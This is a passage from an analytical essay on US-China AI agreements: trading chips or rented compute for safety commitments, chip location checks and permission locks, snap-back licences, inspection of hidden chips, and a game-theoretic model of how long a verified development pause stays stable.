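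In a late 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Sam Winter-Levy described a "strategy of leverage", under which Washington would negotiate access to American chips and models country by country. In return, it might ask a government to report AI incidents, protect model weights from theft, check who rents its data centres or keep a register of chips. Some supporters would also ask for unrelated concessions, such as keeping a distance from Huawei. Winter-Levy presented this as one option without recommending it, and he was writing about countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where the company G42 reportedly removed its Huawei equipment to satisfy Washington. China would be much harder to persuade, since it wants its companies to buy from Huawei.

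O'Keefe warned that a badly designed scheme would let a country abandon its commitments and keep the chips and models it had received. A deal could combine several ways to reduce this risk.

### Paying in instalments

The simplest protection is to send the chips in instalments, each after inspectors have confirmed that China is keeping its commitment. In the earlier example, the leader lost 4 by relaxing its controls. If the two sides split that exchange into ten equal parts, the leader risks only 0.4 at a time, because it sends no more chips if the follower takes an instalment and stops complying.

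This needs no new technology, because the Commerce Department already licenses chip sales. When Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, a Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary argued that the sales would matter far less if Washington limited the number of chips and used each shipment as leverage, as it had by delivering chips slowly to the Middle East. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) argues that export rules should protect the American lead in total compute instead of keeping China's chips a generation behind. Washington could also size the instalments by total compute, so an instalment of newer chips would contain fewer of them.

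However, the leader's exposure is only 0.4 if the follower can't do anything drastic with the chips it already has. Each remaining instalment is worth 0.2 to the follower, because it gains 0.5 from the chips and loses 0.3 by complying. After seven instalments, the last three are worth 0.6. If a secret training run would be worth 1 to the follower at that point, the threat of losing the remaining chips won't deter it. The leader will then have lost 2.8 on the chips it has delivered, plus whatever harm the training run does.

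The chips may also make cheating more attractive. The table assumes that each instalment adds 0.15 to the follower's potential gain from cheating, and that inspectors would always detect it.

| Instalments delivered | Leader's loss on chips so far | Value to the follower of the rest of the deal | Value to the follower of a breach | Does the follower comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.30 | Yes |
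| 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.90 | No |
| 9 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 1.35 | No |

The deal breaks down after the sixth instalment. If inspectors had only a 50% chance of detecting the breach, the follower would expect to lose half as much by cheating, and the deal would break down after the fifth.

Fixing the number of chip instalments causes a problem even if the follower has no tempting opportunity to breach the agreement. The follower has no reason to comply after the last instalment, so a leader that foresees this won't send it. The previous instalment then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it. An open-ended arrangement would be better, and the leader could provide one by replacing ageing chips for as long as the follower complied.

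Delivering chips in instalments suits commitments that a country can break only a little at a time. Hiding one AI accident is unlikely to be worth more to Beijing than years of chip deliveries, but secretly training a model that gives it a military advantage might be.

China would have to trust the United States to send the next shipment and not invent a violation as an excuse to withhold it. The United States would have to worry that a company could pass every inspection while doing the forbidden work on chips it had never declared.

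### Renting instead of selling

The leader can also keep the chips and rent out time on them. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) recommends this because the owner can shut off access at any stage. It adds that every renewal is a chance to negotiate, whereas buyers replace their chips only every three or four years.

Companies already rent compute on a large scale. Noah Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider. The remote-access rule of November 2026 requires an American licence to supply chips for a deal of this size. Washington could grant these licences in return for a safety commitment and withdraw them after a breach.

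Noah Tan warned in May that the United States could use a cloud restriction as leverage only once, because it could no longer threaten a restriction it had already imposed. Short licences would partly restore the threat but make the access less valuable. Many Chinese customers in South-East Asia have reserved compute for five to seven years, and would presumably pay much less for access that Washington might end next quarter.

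Washington can't take back a model that a Chinese company has already trained on rented chips and copied home. Cutting off access stops a forbidden training run only if someone discovers the run before it finishes. Such a run is easier to discover on rented chips than on chips in China, because the owner of a data centre can monitor what its machines are doing. But a customer could hide by renting through front companies or dividing its work among several data centres. Beijing would also have to trust that the owner wasn't spying, and American law allows intelligence agencies to collect information on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers.

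### Chips that report their location or need permission

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update.

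Nvidia has already built software that can verify where its chips are. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that it would come first to the company's Blackwell chips. Customers can choose whether to install it, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, so an agreement would have to make it compulsory. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would also give each advanced chip a digital identity and enter it in a registry.

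Location reports can show that chips have left an agreed data centre, which would justify stopping the next shipment, but not what the chips are computing. They don't let the leader take back anything already shipped, and an owner could disconnect a chip or try to fake its replies. Ansari thinks large-scale faking is possible in theory but hard, because the false signals would have to arrive fast enough.

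A stronger measure would be periodic authorisation, under which a chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received a fresh coded permission. By withholding permission, the leader could take back most of the value of chips it had already delivered. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid permission would fall to 1% of its normal performance. In another, thousands of tiny locks across the chip would each control something essential. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100.

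These locks are not ready for a treaty. Ansari rates them as still needing research, and replacing old hardware takes years. A government with the chips in its own laboratories could try to remove the locks, and the many American chips already in China don't have them. An agreement signed now could use location reports on new chips, but it could not rely on an off-switch.

### Restrictions that return automatically

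A government that discovers a breach may hesitate to punish it, because restoring restrictions would anger the other side and hurt its own exporters. An agreement can guard against this by making the restrictions return unless somebody acts to stop them, as the Iran deal did with UN sanctions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out Ramiah and colleagues' "pause button", recommends that any mismatch between the chips a country declares and the chips it has trigger penalties. These could include losing the right to trade in chips and access to firmware updates.

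A licence could expire every 90 days unless inspectors reported that China was complying. This would also need no new technology. Expiry would stop new shipments, updates and rented access, though chips already delivered would keep working. A country planning to cheat could stockpile chips first, keep its violations just below the level that would make the licence expire, or dispute the inspectors' findings until they no longer mattered.

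China would have to trust whoever decided that a breach had happened. It would probably also ask for protection against an American withdrawal, which Iran lacked in its nuclear deal. For example, China's commitment could lapse automatically if a chip shipment were more than 30 days late. Penalties should also match the offence, so that one late incident report, which might be an honest mistake, doesn't end the whole deal.

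### What inspectors would have to check

Checking incident reports doesn't require counting chips, but incidents that a government has kept quiet are hard to discover. If a Chinese AI system breaks into a foreign company, the company may notice and tell its own government. But only a whistleblower may reveal that a model has escaped its controls inside a Chinese laboratory if it does no damage elsewhere. It would therefore make more sense to trade chips for reports of incidents that cross borders, because other evidence could show whether those reports were complete.

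A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions is much harder to check. Inspectors could read a military's procedures and watch an exercise, but a later software change could remove the human from the process, and chip tracking would not reveal that change.

Mallaby's ban on publishing model weights is the easiest commitment to monitor, because a public release is visible to everyone. His other demand, testing before release, is harder to check if developers want to keep their models secret. One possible solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that can prove which program it ran. Ansari explains that a developer could use one to prove that it ran a particular safety test and what the result was, without revealing the model. But Ansari reported that, as of April 2026, the versions on AI chips didn't yet support work spread across several chips, which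 the largest models need.

Limits on development need the most inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level, while 10,000 would take about three days.

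In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write that inspectors under such a treaty would have to monitor the facilities that countries declare, track new chips from the factory, and find hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks are feasible. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a declared facility, and governments could halt production of advanced chips because so few companies make them.

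Finding hidden chips is the weak point. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site could therefore hold hundreds of times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose without satellites detecting it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the company.

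Some of China's undeclared chips are smuggled American ones. A limit on AI development would probably have to begin with Beijing declaring these chips and Washington promising not to punish the companies that bought them. That promise would be politically awkward, but without it the companies would have a strong reason to keep the chips hidden.

### Why a pause becomes harder to verify

Even if inspectors found every chip on the first day, a pause in development would become harder to verify over time. In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, and total compute doubles every six months. Doubling compute less than doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. The later a country starts cheating, the faster it makes progress.

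A follower that cheated from the first day would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited a year before cheating, it would need only 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7 months. The visible gap between the two countries would stay the same while it waited, but inspectors would have less and less time to discover the cheating before the follower caught up.

Gan then works out when cheating pays. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. If c is the chance that inspectors catch it in time, cheating is worth:

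c × 1 + (1 − c) × 3.2

This equals 2.5 when c is about 32%, so inspectors need at least that chance of success to deter cheating. As the time available shrinks, they have to look harder each month to keep the same chance. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it won't accept monitoring that reduces its payoff by more than that. Under Gan's assumption about how much monitoring reduces payoffs, the necessary monitoring exceeds this limit once the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

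| Assumption | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same, verified amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader takes two months to restart its own programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Gan chose the values for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. In another version with much higher risks of catastrophe, the pause is workable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Early on, racing is so dangerous that the leader wouldn't carry out its threat to restart, and the follower knows it. Deterrence is also weaker than it may sound, since a country that cheated despite a 32% chance of detection would still succeed 68% of the time.

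Selling chips to the trailing country in return for a pause would leave less time to respond if it broke the agreement. Renting it computing power would be less dangerous, because the owner could cut off access as soon as inspectors reported a suspected violation. The two countries could also preserve more time to respond by agreeing to install fewer new chips.

### The objection to an American off-switch

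The more easily the United States can revoke China's access to chips, the less China will want them. If a chip needs American permission to run, the United States could shut it off during a crisis over Taiwan, even if China had kept its promises on AI. Chinese officials already object to much milder measures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over verification functions. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reports that the regulators feared location checks could be used for monitoring. Nvidia denied having any hidden access.

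Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disabling is that many governments would refuse to give one country that much power over them. One possible solution is to share control, so that chips would run only with coded approval from all or most of an agreed group of governments. Nobody has built a prototype, and it isn't clear what should happen if a government doesn't respond.

The voting rule would be difficult to settle. If chips needed regular permission from both the United States and China, either could shut them down by refusing. If both had to agree before a chip could be disabled, China could break the agreement and then block the shutdown of its chips. Other governments would therefore need the deciding votes, and the United States and China would have to agree on which governments to trust. The United States could make the arrangement fairer by putting the same locks on its own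 chips, but the American armed forces would then have the same objection as China.

Beijing would also have to believe that the chips had no second, secret switch. Ansari describes proposals to use open-source designs for the part of the chip that checks permissions. Chinese engineers could study the published design, but they would also need to confirm that the factory had followed it.

A neutral data centre would avoid some of these problems. A third country could host the chips and rent them to Chinese companies, and the operator would cut off access only if an international panel found a breach. China would risk losing some computing time, but not the machines that ran its hospitals or power grid. But the chips would still contain American technology, so the panel would be independent only as long as the US government chose not to use its export laws against the operator.
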